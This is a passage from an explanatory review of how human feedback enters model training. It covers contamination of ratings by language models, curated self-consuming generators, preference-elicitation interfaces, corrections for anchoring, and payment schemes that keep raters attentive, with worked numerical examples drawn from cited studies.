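A rater may also ask a language model which answer is better and submit its choice. The developer may then record a machine's judgement as a person's, which contaminates the feedback more severely than anchoring does. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) notes that model outputs now enter the annotation pipelines that supply training data.

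Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, but some raters consult a language model that always picks B. If 30% of the raters submit the model's choice, only 42% of the recorded votes go to A, and the majority switches to B. If one rater in six does this, the vote is tied. When the model they consult is an earlier version of the one they are judging, its preferences enter the training data labelled as human preferences, and the next version learns them.

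Developers sometimes use machine judgements openly. Munos and colleagues suggest building a first version of the preference model from a language model's comparisons and then correcting it with human data. The developer then knows which judgements came from a machine and can give them less weight, which is not possible when raters consult a model without the developer's knowledge.

### Training on what people picked

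People can shape a model without rating anything for its developer. Midjourney, an image generator, shows four pictures for each prompt, and users pick one to enlarge. The JourneyDB dataset contains such enlarged pictures, which developers can use to train other models. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) shows that repeatedly training a model on outputs people pick moves it towards outputs that people prefer, even without a reward model.

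Suppose a generator makes warm and cool pictures equally often and shows them in random pairs, and people pick the warm picture from a mixed pair 73% of the time. If the warm share is p, the share among the chosen pictures is

p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.73

The first term covers pairs of two warm pictures, and the second covers mixed pairs. Training each new model on the chosen pictures raises the share of warm pictures from 50% to 62%, then to 72%, and to 93% after five rounds. Cool pictures eventually disappear, although people chose them in more than a quarter of mixed pairs.

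Larger galleries speed this up. Ferbach and colleagues prove that with very large galleries, t rounds of selection have the same effect as RLHF with a penalty weight of β = 1/t, so each further round is equivalent to weakening the penalty. They also show that the average reward rises fastest when the outputs differ most in reward, and that these differences vanish in the long run. The loop converges on the outputs with the highest reward and loses variety.

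Adding real data preserves some variety. If half the training data in the example is real photographs, split equally between warm and cool, the warm share settles at 61%. Real data works less well if some people choose pictures to do harm. In image experiments, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data did not protect a model against such choices.

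Ferbach and colleagues' result assumes that people's preferences stay fixed. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let preferences drift towards whatever the model currently produces. Suppose users start with no preference between warm and cool pictures, but the generator happens to make 60% warm ones. Users slowly come to prefer warm pictures and pick them more often, so each new generator makes more of them, until it makes only warm ones. If 60% of the pictures had been cool at the start, the process would have ended with only cool ones. Users like the pictures they end up with in both cases, so their satisfaction doesn't show that the model has found what they originally wanted.

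Wei and colleagues prove that a large enough share of fixed reference data removes this dependence on the starting point and leaves a single stable outcome. The share that guarantees this may be impractically large. One of their general bounds allows a round of selection to magnify the difference between two models up to 139 times when choices follow the standard formula and rewards lie between −1 and 1. A guarantee based on that bound alone would limit user-selected outputs to less than 1% of the training data. Because the bound covers the worst case, much less reference data may be enough in practice.

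### When two models feed each other

Zhang and colleagues study two models that each also train on the other's outputs. They prove that the models converge to a single stable point if both receive enough real data. But more human selection can lower a model's rewards at that point.

In a made-up example, a caption model learns from captions that people pick, and people pick vivid, short ones. Each round, selection adds 1 point of vividness and removes 1 point of detail compared with an unselected model. An image model trained on the less detailed captions produces plainer pictures, and captions written for these pictures lose 1.5 points of vividness. Compared with captions produced without any selection, the captions are 1 point more vivid in the first round but half a point less vivid from the second round on. A developer who checked only the first round would conclude that selection was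 working.

The paper's own worked example also has a loss of half a point at its stable point, but ordinary retraining would never reach that point. Each full exchange between the two models multiplies one type of deviation by about −1.64, so the models swing further and further from it. The example therefore falls outside the paper's conditions for convergence. The caption example does converge, so the conclusion that selection can backfire at a reachable stable point still holds.

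Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect with two image generators, one rewarded for warm colours and the other for cool ones. Each model's training data was half real and half selected. They then added 2,000 selected images per round to the warm model's data, which raised the selected share from 50% to 60% and lowered the real share to 40%. The additional images increased the warm model's reward when no more than 30% of its generated data came from the cool model, but reduced it in a setting where that share was larger. The share of real data fell by the same amount in every setting, so this drop cannot by itself explain why the reward rose in some and fell in another.

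A colour formula made the selections in this experiment, so there were no inconsistent or changing judgements. The harm came from two consistent but opposing preferences.

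## Remedies in how people are asked

A developer can try to repair a feedback loop by changing what people see and how they answer, without changing the optimiser. Ou and colleagues ended their 2022 paper with four untested suggestions for a better interface, after most of the artists' longer searches had failed. The same group's interface experiment compared different ways of answering, so it did not test those suggestions.

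### Four suggestions for the 3D-modelling loop

A timeline of saved results would let artists return to earlier meshes and compare them with new ones. This addresses the fear of losing a good result, because someone who has saved a variant of quality 70 need not reject a 68 in the hope of seeing the 70 again. People could also put the latest picture beside the first, which could reveal a slow loss of sharpness over many rounds. If the software records these comparisons, the optimiser also gets direct evidence of how results from different rounds compare. However, going back takes time, and people may stop exploring once they have saved a favourite.

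The interface could also display whether the optimiser is exploring or refining, so that artists know a poor gallery may be deliberate exploration. But a rule such as expected improvement has no separate modes, so a designer has to decide where refining ends and exploring begins. The label might also become an anchor. People who expect "refined" variants to be better may rate them higher, just as people rated a television episode higher when they saw a high prediction. Designers could measure this effect by assigning the labels at random for some users.

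Showing people earlier variants again would test whether they still judge them the same way. Ou and colleagues note that this takes extra rounds and assumes stable preferences, since a different answer may reflect a new goal. Repeats also reveal little about one person when the variants are close. Under the Thurstone model, someone who prefers one variant by 1 standard deviation of her judgement noise gives the same answer twice only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who guesses. It would take about 80 repeats to have an 80% chance of telling these two people apart. It makes more sense to repeat pairs that the person judged very different, because a reversal there is unlikely to be a slip.

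The last suggestion was to highlight what changed between rounds, which should prevent oversights. Highlighting differences within a round as well would have shown the artist that two of his four heads were identical, though it might not have helped with the faulty wheel, whose defect was at the back. Ou and colleagues add that artists could mark the part of a mesh that led to their rating. This would give the developer a reason as well as a score, but add work to every round.

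### Six ways to give an opinion

For the interface experiment, Ou and colleagues collected data from 635 people in 25 countries and kept data from the 360 who passed quality checks, such as spending at least three seconds per round on a text. Each person used one of six interfaces for either three news articles or three photographs, so there were 30 people for each combination of interface and task.

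| Interface | What the person does | Can two results be equal? |
|---|---|---|
| Single rating | Rates one result with a slider | No |
| Pair | Picks one of two results | Yes |
| Several ratings | Rates each result with its own slider | Yes |
| Strict ranking | Puts all results in order | No |
| Ranking with ties | Puts results in order, and several may share a place | Yes |
| Ranking with distance | Sorts results into boxes from "terrible" to "excellent" | Yes |

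All six also had an "I don't know" option.

Suppose one photograph is superb and two are awful. Someone ranking with ties puts the superb one first and the other two second, and the software closes any gap she leaves between the ranks. Ranking with distance keeps the gap, because she can put one photograph in "excellent" and two in "terrible". If all three were awful, she could put them all in "terrible", whereas an order alone cannot show that they are all bad.

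In both tasks, single ratings took more rounds than either pairs or several ratings at once. But the published test statistics imply 90 observations per interface, so the tests treated each person's three sessions as if they came from different people. If those sessions were very similar, the difference in rounds between single ratings and pairs might not be significant in either task. Larger galleries took longer per round, but rating several results together took less time per result than rating them one at a time.

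The researchers report that the measured outcomes moved in a consistent direction under all six interfaces. The summaries got shorter, and the brightness, contrast, colour temperature and tint of the photographs changed steadily. These colour measures only record how far a photograph has moved from the original, so a loop that made every face slightly more orange in each round would also pass this test. For the summaries, the researchers report progress in the text on ROUGE-1, another measure of overlap with a human-written text, but their table shows no significant change (p = 0.495).

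The optimiser also had few rounds in which to benefit from better answers. Based on the fitted averages, a typical session of ranking with distance lasted about seven rounds for text and nine for photographs. If these figures include the four initial rounds of evenly spread proposals, the optimiser used its estimate to choose variants in only about three rounds for text and five for photographs.

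### The case for ranking with distance

Ou and colleagues recommend ranking with distance when a system can ask only a few questions, and comparing pairs when people need to decide quickly. They advise against single ratings for this kind of loop. They think the labelled boxes help people remember how they judged earlier results and connect one round to the next, since "excellent" should mean the same in round three as in round eight. This would address shifting standards only if the labels keep their meaning, which is uncertain because the artist who called one model in every round terrible was already using such labels.

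According to the paper, the optimiser in all three ranking interfaces used only the order of the results. The distances could therefore improve the search only indirectly, by leading people to rank more carefully.

According to the paper's prose, ranking with distance produced significantly higher learned utilities than every other interface it could be compared with, in both tasks. The table does not support this for text, where the estimated advantage was 0.007 over strict ranking (p = 0.78) and 0.024 over ranking with ties (p = 0.39). For photographs, the advantage was about 0.06 over each (p = 0.032 and p = 0.028), but neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for making two comparisons.

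Even a clear difference in learned utility would be hard to interpret, because the utilities may not share a scale. Suppose two people like the same photograph equally well, but one picks it over a rival nine times out of ten and the other six times out of ten. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the estimated utility gap between the two photographs is ln(9/1) = 2.2 for the first person and ln(6/4) = 0.4 for the second. A higher learned utility may reflect more consistent answers rather than a better photograph. It may also arise because a ranking supplies more comparisons, which lets the optimiser's estimates move further from their starting value of zero even if people like the results no better.

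Another source of doubt is that sliders and rankings used different optimisers. The researchers' simulations showed that each optimiser beat random search on four mathematical test problems, but did not show that the optimisers were equally good.

Satisfaction scores avoid the problem of scale, but the prose and the table again don't match. For text, the prose gives an average of 63.75 for pairs and 73.67 for ranking with ties. The fitted values in the table are about 69 for pairs and 59 for ranking with ties, which reverses the order. Ranking with distance is at about 65, not significantly different from pairs. For photographs, the table puts ranking with ties ahead of pairs, at 64 to 58, with ranking with distance in between. The results section also reports that people were not significantly more satisfied with pairs than with single ratings in the text task, but the table lists that difference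 as significant (p < 0.001).

Participants who ranked photographs with distance rated the clarity of their own feedback at 83 out of 100, compared with 69 for people who used pairs. There was no such difference for text. On this evidence, ranking with distance is a reasonable choice for a developer who wants more information per round, but it is not clear that it leads to better results than other rankings or pairs. The researchers have published their data and analysis scripts, so someone could resolve the contradictions without running the experiment again.

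### "Equally good" and "I don't know"

Offering "equal" and "I don't know" as separate answers should prevent the false preferences that forced choices produce, and the experiment suggests that people need both. In the text task, people who had no option to rank two results equally chose "I don't know" about six times as often as those who did. Presumably many of them thought the results were equally good and chose the closest available answer. A developer who offers "I don't know" without "equal" will therefore overestimate how often people have no opinion.

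A slider has a similar problem, because its midpoint can mean "average" or "no idea". Ou and colleagues found no significant difference between people's use of the midpoint and of "I don't know", and took this to confirm earlier work that treats them as equivalent. But their Bayes factor of 0.64 is only weak evidence of no difference, since it means the data were only about 1.6 times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. Even if people used the two answers equally often, they could still mean different things by them.

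The experiment could not test whether "I don't know" answers improve a search, because the optimiser for pairs and rankings discarded them. With pairs, one such answer wastes the whole round, while in a gallery of four, setting one variant aside still leaves three of the six comparisons. The option also gives people an easy way to avoid a difficult judgement. Participants rated its helpfulness below 50 out of 100 on average in every pair and ranking interface. The lowest average was 22, for ranking photographs with distance, perhaps because the labelled boxes already let people say most of what they wanted.

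### Keeping the best variant in view

Suppose someone prefers variant A to B, C and D in one round, and E to F, G and H in the next. She has never compared A with E, so the optimiser has to infer which is better from their settings. If the loop instead shows A again with E, F and G, and she picks E, her choice shows that she prefers E to A. If her preferences are transitive, she also prefers E to B, C and D. Keeping the best variant in every comparison therefore allows variants from different rounds to be compared, and it spares her the disappointment of seeing a favourite disappear.

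In the interface experiment, the optimiser for pairs and rankings was designed to show the favourite again alongside something new. Ou and colleagues argue that rankings that don't record how far apart the options are need this shared variant, because nothing else connects one round directly to another. They did not run a version without it, so the experiment does not measure how much it helps. The shared variant also complicates the comparison with single ratings, since an interface that displays one result at a time cannot show the favourite and something new together. Part of the advantage of pairs may come from having the favourite in view rather than from the form of the question.

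Repeating the favourite in every round leaves less room for new variants. Over 20 rounds, a gallery of four can show 80 different variants, but only 61 if one place always goes to the current best. With pairs, the number falls from 40 to 21. People may also come to recognise the favourite and judge the others against it, which makes it harder to beat. Changing its position in each round would at least stop it from benefiting from a habit of picking the picture on the left.

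Keeping the favourite in view does not prevent the slow loss of sharpness that a timeline could expose, or help someone with cyclical preferences, because in both cases a new favourite keeps replacing the old one. It is also unclear which favourite the loop should keep, since the optimiser selects the variant with the highest estimated utility, which may not be the one the person would have saved.

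### Judging before the machine answers

An interface can hide a machine's suggestion or predicted rating until the person has answered. This keeps it from influencing that answer and gives the developer a less contaminated judgement to learn from. The variants themselves cannot be hidden, because people have to see a photograph to judge it.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of delaying an AI's suggestion. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, which a simulated AI identified correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately, while others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or ask for it. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people in the three delayed groups followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw it immediately. The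 delayed groups found the right ingredient in 27% of these cases and the immediate group in 8%, but people without any AI found it in 49%.

These figures pool the three designs, which did not differ significantly, so they do not isolate the effect of deciding first. Across all questions, including those the AI got right, people performed no better than with immediate suggestions. For the complete task, which also required choosing the best replacement, the benefit when the AI was wrong was significant only among people who enjoy demanding mental work.

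Deciding first can also take longer. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 316 people solved logic puzzles about prescribing medicine for sick aliens. Under time pressure, participants who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation followed its wrong or second-best recommendations 44% of the time, compared with 59% for those who saw it straight away. Their accuracy was about the same, at 76% and 74%, but they took 55 seconds per puzzle instead of 41. Without time pressure, neither the time taken nor the reliance on these recommendations differed significantly.

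A developer might save time by asking only some people to answer first, and only on some cases. In an exploratory analysis, Swaroop and colleagues found that people who tended to over-rely on the AI solved hard puzzles more accurately when they answered first (70%, up from 55%). The others improved little and took longer. People's reliance in the first half of the session predicted their reliance in the second, so a system could identify who needs the extra step, though it would first have to observe how they respond to known AI mistakes.

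Experts do not necessarily take longer when they make a diagnosis before seeing an AI's. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw an AI's assessment at once and others after making a provisional diagnosis, and both groups spent about the same time. Those who diagnosed first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When it disagreed with them, they rarely changed their minds and were less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion.

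Radiologists' reluctance to revise a provisional diagnosis may be a disadvantage for the patient, since the AI was more accurate than they were. People who have committed to an answer can ignore good advice as well as bad. In this study, though, seeing the AI's assessment from the start improved diagnoses only marginally, because the radiologists also adopted its errors. The reluctance matters less to a developer who wants independent diagnoses for retraining, because the system can record the provisional diagnosis whatever the radiologist decides afterwards.

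People may dislike the extra step. Fogliato and colleagues found that radiologists who diagnosed first considered the AI less useful. Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off in which people gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced over-reliance. Their evidence is mixed. People who trusted and liked the system more did perform worse when it was wrong. But average trust and preference did not differ significantly between the forced and immediate designs. Only perceived complexity did, at 2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale.

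A person can judge a case before seeing the machine's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) proposes that a person and an AI judge each case independently and that a human approves the final choice. Agreement between them is then stronger evidence that the answer is right. Suppose both are right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and make their errors independently. They agree in 68% of cases, and their shared answer is right in 94% of those. Someone can then concentrate on the 32% of cases where they disagree. The calculation does not hold for an AI retrained on the same person's decisions, because its errors would resemble that person's.

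Answering first also does not stop people from being influenced by what they see afterwards. Glickman and Sharot's participants answered first, and their judgement still shifted. In the example of the dented car, the assessor and the model settled at 56.7 when her judgement moved towards the model's score. If the company retrained only on the scores she entered before seeing the model's, they would settle at 58.2, closer to the correct 60 but still too low.

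## Remedies in how feedback is modelled and collected

However good the interface is, people's answers will reflect slips, changes of mind and the influence of the machine's earlier outputs. A developer can account for these by changing what the optimiser infers from the answers, or by collecting extra answers that reveal them. Most of these remedies relax one assumption about the person but require more questions or a new assumption.

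### Careless answers

The Thurstone model expects errors mainly between variants that are close in utility, but a careless click can reverse any comparison. To allow for this, the developer can assume that the person clicks at random in a share c of the rounds:

P(person picks a over b) = (1 − c) × Φ( (f(a) − f(b)) / (√2·σ) ) + c/2

In the earlier example with σ = 0.5, the model gave a 0.2% chance that someone would pick a variant two units worse. With c = 5%, the chance is 2.7%, so a single contrary click changes the estimates much less. However, the optimiser learns more slowly from people who never click carelessly, and it still treats a cycle or a new goal as error.

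Asking the same question twice helps most after a surprising answer. Suppose 5% of a person's answers are slips, and the optimiser assigns a 90% probability to her preferring a warm portrait to a cool one. If she picks the cool one, the probability that she prefers it rises from 10% to 68%. A second cool answer raises it to 98%, and a warm one returns it to 10%. If she picks the warm one first, the probability that she prefers it rises to 99%, and a contrary second answer lowers it only to 90%. When rounds are limited, the optimiser could therefore repeat a question only when the answer is surprising and affects where it searches next. This works only if the slips are independent, and someone who remembers her first answer may repeat it to appear consistent.

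Inconsistency between people calls for other methods. In *(De)Noise*, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues had 643 people estimate the prices of 30 New York apartments and then review their estimates. Reviewing the estimates one at a time without help did not make them significantly more accurate. When people saw a machine's estimate, their answers moved closer to the true price by $104,863 on average.

Another group received no price estimates. Instead, they reviewed pairs of apartments that a model trained on 800 other people's comparisons predicted they had ranked differently from most people. Their estimates improved by $33,132 and moved $26,486 closer to the average participant's. Telling people that they disagreed with the majority made no significant difference.

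Machine advice increased agreement the most, by $122,188, but everyone saw the same advice, so their agreement was no longer independent evidence. The selected pairs bias the answers less, but they still draw people's attention only to judgements that differ from the majority's. This is useful for apartment prices, because the majority was usually right about which of two apartments cost more, but for photographs it could remove real differences in taste.

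### Forgetting old answers

The optimiser can follow a change of goal by giving older answers less weight. Suppose it multiplies the weight of every earlier answer by r in each new round. The table shows the results for two people who compare a warm and a cool portrait in every round. One picks warm ten times, then changes her goal and picks cool from then on. The other prefers warm throughout but picks it only 73% of the time.

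| r | Rounds until the new goal ranks first | Chance that the unchanged person's favourite ranks second after 20 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no forgetting) | 11 | under 1% |
| 0.9 | 5 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 3 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 27% |

At r = 0.5, the latest answer outweighs all earlier ones combined. The optimiser therefore responds immediately to a real change of mind, but also to every mistaken answer.

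Change detection keeps all the answers until there is evidence of a new goal, then discards the old ones. A simple rule is to start afresh after three cool answers in a row. For the person who changed her goal, the rule also takes three rounds to detect the change. But someone who prefers warm and picks it 73% of the time has a 24% chance of giving three cool answers in a row at some point in a 20-round session. If only 5% of her answers are slips, the chance falls to 0.2%.

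A forgetting rate or detection rule has to suit the level of noise in the person's answers, which is unknown at the start. Repeating questions can help to estimate the noise, but it uses up rounds. With so few answers, it may be more reliable to let people say that they want something different now.

### Separate questions for separate criteria

The woman with three portraits ranked them consistently on skin tone, on sharpness and on atmosphere, and only her overall choices formed a cycle. If the loop asks about each criterion separately, it can learn three utility functions without contradictions, but it must then combine them. Suppose a first place on a criterion counts 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. With weights of 50%, 30% and 20% for skin tone, sharpness and atmosphere, A scores 1.2, B 1.1 and C 0.7. With equal weights, all three score 1. Separate questions therefore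 reveal the trade-off, but she still has to decide how much each criterion matters. They also triple the number of answers she has to give.

Liao and colleagues trained their optimiser on many combinations of objectives, such as speed and accuracy, so that it can adjust its search without further training when the designer changes the weights. This is practical when the system can measure each objective. When pooled preferences contain a majority cycle, there may be no agreed weights to enter, but the Nash methods for language models do not need a single score.

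Some criteria don't need a person's judgement. In *Constrained Preferential Bayesian Optimization and Its Application in Banner Ad Design*, Iwai, Kumagae and colleagues (2025) asked designers which of two banner advertisements they preferred, while a separate program predicted how often people would click on each. Their preliminary study had found no positive correlation between designers' preferences and real click rates, so it made little sense to ask designers to judge both.

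Their system looks for the most attractive banner whose predicted click rate meets a target. To choose the next pair, it maximises

P(both banners meet the target) × expected utility of the better banner

If the banners have a 90% and an 80% chance of meeting the target, the first factor is 0.72, since the method treats the two chances as independent. In simulations, the method found better solutions than asking for preferences alone or automatically naming the banner that met the target as the winner. In the simulated banner task, it did so only after the researchers had trained its estimate of click rates on 1,000 random colour settings. Those settings were quick to evaluate because each prediction took about 0.3 milliseconds. A developer who had to measure real clicks could not prepare the search this way.

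Multiplying also makes the choice of pair depend on the zero point of the utility scale, which comparisons do not determine. Suppose one pair has an expected best utility of 1 and a 90% chance of meeting the target, and another has a utility of 2 and a 50% chance. The products are 0.9 and 1.0, so the designer sees the second pair. Adding 10 to all utilities fits her past choices equally well, but the products become 9.9 and 6, so she sees the first. In practice, the optimiser's starting guess sets the zero point, so this technical default partly determines how the system balances attractiveness against click rate.

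Eleven professional designers tried the system, and nine answered favourably when asked about stress. One complained that the version without the click-rate target often showed "ridiculously bad" candidates. But Iwai and colleagues had told the designers to consider only their preference when using the new system, and both preference and clicks when using the other version, so part of the relief may have come from the easier instructions. The researchers had also assured the designers that the click-rate program was validated, and they did not measure whether the finished banners attracted more clicks.

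### Borrowing other people's preferences

An optimiser with few answers to work from can start from what earlier users liked. The photo-tuning system of Li and colleagues keeps a separate model of each earlier session. It gives more weight to models whose predictions match those of the new user's own model on the pairs that user has compared. The earlier models lose influence as the session goes on. Under the published formula and settings, they would have none straight after the third round, although the researchers may have meant a slower fade.

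The figures reported above, 5.86 rounds with earlier users' data and 9.54 without, exclude searches that failed. People with the data were satisfied within 15 rounds in 97% of their searches, compared with only 77% for people without it. If each failed search counts as 15 rounds, the difference grows from 3.7 rounds to about 4.7. Data from people who had aimed at other moods also helped, with an average of 7.41 rounds.

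The earlier users were 12 people aged 25 to 29, and their preferences filled the gaps until the new user had given enough answers. The new users were of a similar age, so the study doesn't show how well this works for someone with a very different idea of a "warm" photograph. Weighting by similarity helps only if at least one earlier user shared the new user's taste. And if people form their preferences during the session, the earlier users' examples may shape what the new user wants. She might then be satisfied sooner partly because she has learned what other people mean by "warm".

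Liao and colleagues avoided collecting data from earlier users by simulating them. For a virtual-reality keyboard, they used established formulas such as Fitts' law, which uses a target's size and distance to predict how long it takes to hit. They varied the numbers in the formulas to create many artificial users with different abilities, then trained the optimiser on them. The trained optimiser needed significantly fewer rounds with real people than a standard one.

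Their system also checks whether a real person resembles the simulated ones. If simulated users average 30 words per minute on a certain keyboard with a standard deviation of 5, someone who types 20 is two standard deviations away, which has a probability of about 4.6%. The system averages such probabilities over the rounds. From the fourth round, if the average p̄ is below a threshold τ, it gives the ordinary expected-improvement rule a weight of

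(τ − p̄)/τ

and the trained strategy the rest. With p̄ = 0.046 and τ = 0.2, the ordinary rule gets 77% of the weight. This protects unusual users from the worst effects of a bad prior, though only after three rounds.

Fitts' law predicts how long people take to point at a target, but no equivalent formula exists for a preference for warm photographs. A developer who simulated people's taste would have to invent one and fill the gaps with their own assumptions.

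### Estimating the pull of a displayed answer

A developer has to measure the machine's influence on people's ratings before removing it. For example, an insurance assessor could score the damage to four cars without help, then score it again after seeing the model's scores.

| Dent | Assessor alone | Model's score | Assessor with model | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 52 | 58.6 |
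| 2 | 50 | 60 | 52 | 47.6 |
| 3 | 70 | 50 | 65 | 73.2 |
| 4 | 40 | 60 | 49 | 43.0 |

For each dent, the gap is the model's score minus her blind score, and the shift is how far her answer moved. The anchoring weight that best fits all four is

w = sum of (gap × shift) / sum of gap² = 460/1300 = 0.35

The developer can then reverse the anchoring formula:

own judgement = (assisted judgement − w × displayed value) / (1 − w)

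This gives the corrected scores in the last column. On average, the assisted scores differ from the blind ones by 6 points and the corrected scores by 2.5, though this overstates the method's accuracy because w was estimated from the same four cases. Adomavicius and colleagues explored corrections of this kind for film and television ratings. The pull varies between people, so using the same w for everyone would overcorrect some people's scores and undercorrect others'.

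The correction also fails if some people copy the model's score and the rest ignore it. With w = 0.35 and a model score of 40 for dent 1, the correction changes an independent score of 60 to 71 and leaves a copied 40 unchanged. The average may still be right, but both individual scores are wrong.

Dividing by 1 − w also enlarges any noise in the assisted answers. At w = 0.35, random errors grow by about half. At w = 0.9 they grow tenfold, and it takes 100 corrected answers to estimate an average as precisely as one equally noisy blind answer would. At w = 1 the assisted answers contain no information about the person's own judgement.

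### Keeping some judgements blind

A developer can withhold the machine's output in a random share of cases, so that the judgements in those cases need no correction for its influence. The selection must be random because cases that people choose to judge alone may be unusually easy or important.

Blind judgements also limit the errors that build up during retraining. In the earlier example, each retraining added an error of 2 points. With an anchoring weight of 0.9 and an assessor whose own judgement stayed fixed, the model would have ended up 20 points too high. If a fifth of the training data comes from blind judgements, the long-run error is

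2 / (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 7 points

The same data can be used to estimate w without asking anyone to judge a case twice. If assessors' scores for a type of dent have a standard deviation of 10 and the model scores it 20 points too low, about 100 blind scores and a much larger number of assisted ones would be enough to estimate w to within about 0.1. The developer has to compare cases where the model errs in the same direction, because errors in opposite directions would cancel out and hide the model's influence.

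The software should record what the person saw before each judgement, including the displayed score, the other variants and the model version. Without that record, nobody can later tell an independent confirmation from a copied answer. Even a careful log will not show that a rater consulted an outside language model unless the rater reports it.

Blind judgements can't reveal a lasting shift in people's own judgement, such as the one Glickman and Sharot found. The developer can detect such a shift only by checking some cases against ground truth, such as the actual cost of repairing a dented car. The checks need to include cases where the person and the model agreed, because an error they share produces no disagreement. Even 100 correct answers in a random check are consistent with an error rate of about 3%.

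### Why payment for accuracy stops working

A company may try to keep raters attentive by paying them for correct answers. This works less well as the model improves, because a rater who accepts the model's answers earns almost as much as one who checks them. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, work out how expensive it becomes to keep raters attentive.

In a simple case, the model is wrong with probability p, and a rater who makes an effort e, between 0 and 1, catches a share e of its errors. The effort costs her e²/2 dollars' worth of trouble per task. If the company pays R for each correct answer, her expected gain is

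R × (1 − p + pe) − e²/2

which is highest at e = Rp. To have her catch 80% of the errors, the company must pay $8 per answer if the model is wrong 10% of the time and $80 if it is wrong 1% of the time. The effort itself costs her only 32 cents in both cases. Most of the money pays for answers that were right before she looked at them.

Yin and colleagues prove that any linear payment for accuracy must rise at least in proportion to 1/p. More complicated schemes might cost less, but for raters who care only about their average earnings, the payment must still rise at least in proportion to log(1/p), so it grows without limit as the model improves. This bound covers schemes that check a random sample of answers or reward agreement with other raters. The result holds only if payments are never negative. In the example, an $80 fine for each missed error would create the same incentive and cost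 a careful rater only 16 cents per task on average, but few people would accept such a contract.

The proposed remedy is for the company to make the model display a wrong answer in a random share ρ of tasks and pay the rater a bonus b for each one she corrects. Her optimal effort is then e = ρb, whatever the model's real error rate. With 5% planted errors and a $16 bonus, she again catches 80% of errors, and the expected bonus is 64 cents per task.

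This works only if raters can't tell planted errors from real ones. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing past model mistakes that people have already corrected, because these look natural. A rater who asks another chatbot to check the displayed answer could still find many planted errors with little effort. Planted errors also make the model look worse than it is. If its real error rate is 1%, raters will see errors in about 6% of tasks and may start to reject its correct answers too. The method also needs a known correct answer, so it can check whether a rater notices a hole in a mesh but not whether she has thought about which of two good photographs she prefers.

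Yin and colleagues also use the checked cases to correct an average of the model's labels. Suppose the model's average damage score is 50, and raters lower it by 4 points on average in a random sample of cases. If raters catch 80% of the errors, the correction should be 4/0.8 = 5 points, which gives an average of 45. If they catch only 60%, the correction should be about 6.7 points, which gives 43.3. The share of planted errors that raters catch could be used to estimate the share of real errors they catch, if both kinds are equally easy to spot.

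The company can save money by checking cases at a rate proportional to the typical size of the model's error on them, and weighting the results to compensate. Yin and colleagues report that, for the same precision, their full method needed about 80% less money in a test on an opinion survey and about 70% less in a test on protein data. But they calculated raters' effort from a formula, so these tests don't show how real raters would respond to planted errors and bonuses.

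### Recalibrating after every case

A machine can express its uncertainty by listing several possible answers. Developers usually calibrate such lists on past cases, for example by including enough answers that the list contains the correct one 95% of the time. This calibration fails when a person and a machine exchange proposals over several rounds. The machine's first list changes what the person proposes next, and the machine's next list depends on that proposal. A new rule for making lists therefore changes the conversations, so past conversations no longer show how well the rule will work.

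Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, recalibrate after every case instead. They limit two kinds of failure, harm and missed rescue. In the version they tested, harm occurs if the person's list contains the correct answer in some round but the machine's reply leaves it out. A missed rescue occurs if the correct answer is missing from the person's last list and the machine does not supply it.

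The machine has one cut-off for answers the person has listed and another for the rest. It includes an answer if 1 minus its estimated probability is no higher than the relevant cut-off. After each case, once the correct answer is known, it updates each cut-off:

new cut-off = max(0, old cut-off + η × (failure − target rate))

Here failure is 1 if the machine fails and 0 if it succeeds, and η sets the step size. With η = 0.1 and a target of 5%, a failure raises the cut-off by 0.095 and a success lowers it by 0.005. At a cut-off of 0.80, the machine includes answers with a probability of at least 20%. One failure lowers that minimum to 10.5%, and it takes 19 successes to bring it back to 20%.

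Whatever the person does, the failure rate over the first T cases is at most

target rate + (1 + η)/(ηT)

In the example, that is 16% after 100 cases and 6.1% after 1,000. The guarantee doesn't depend on a model of how people respond, so it still holds if they learn, tire or start to copy the machine. But it takes many cases to become useful, and it applies to the average over all of them, so in a system with many users, some may experience far more failures than others.

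Noorani and colleagues tested the method with 50 people who counted shapes in pictures shown for one second. Participants gave a range of three numbers, saw the machine's list, looked again for half a second and revised their range. In the group with strict targets for harm, people whose first range was correct abandoned it 5.1% of the time when the machine caused no harm and 35.3% of the time when it did. That comparison exaggerates the machine's influence if difficult pictures make both the person and the machine less certain. Better evidence is that people randomly assigned a machine with a 30% target for harm abandoned correct answers more often than those assigned one with a 5% target.

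The guarantee covers the machine's lists, not the person's final decision. A machine could satisfy it by listing every possible answer, which would not help the person decide. The machine also has to learn the correct answer after each case. This is possible for shapes in a picture and for some diagnoses, but a photo-tuning loop never receives a correct answer to recalibrate on.

### When to stop asking

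With a fixed budget, everyone answers the same number of questions. Iwai and colleagues asked for 50 comparisons per banner, which took about three and a half minutes at an average of 4.2 seconds each. A fixed budget is easy to plan for, and some optimisers rely on it. Liao and colleagues' optimiser moves from exploring to refining according to the share of the budget already used, so someone who leaves early may have seen only exploratory proposals. But a fixed budget wastes the time of people who are satisfied after five rounds and cuts off those who need more rounds than it allows.

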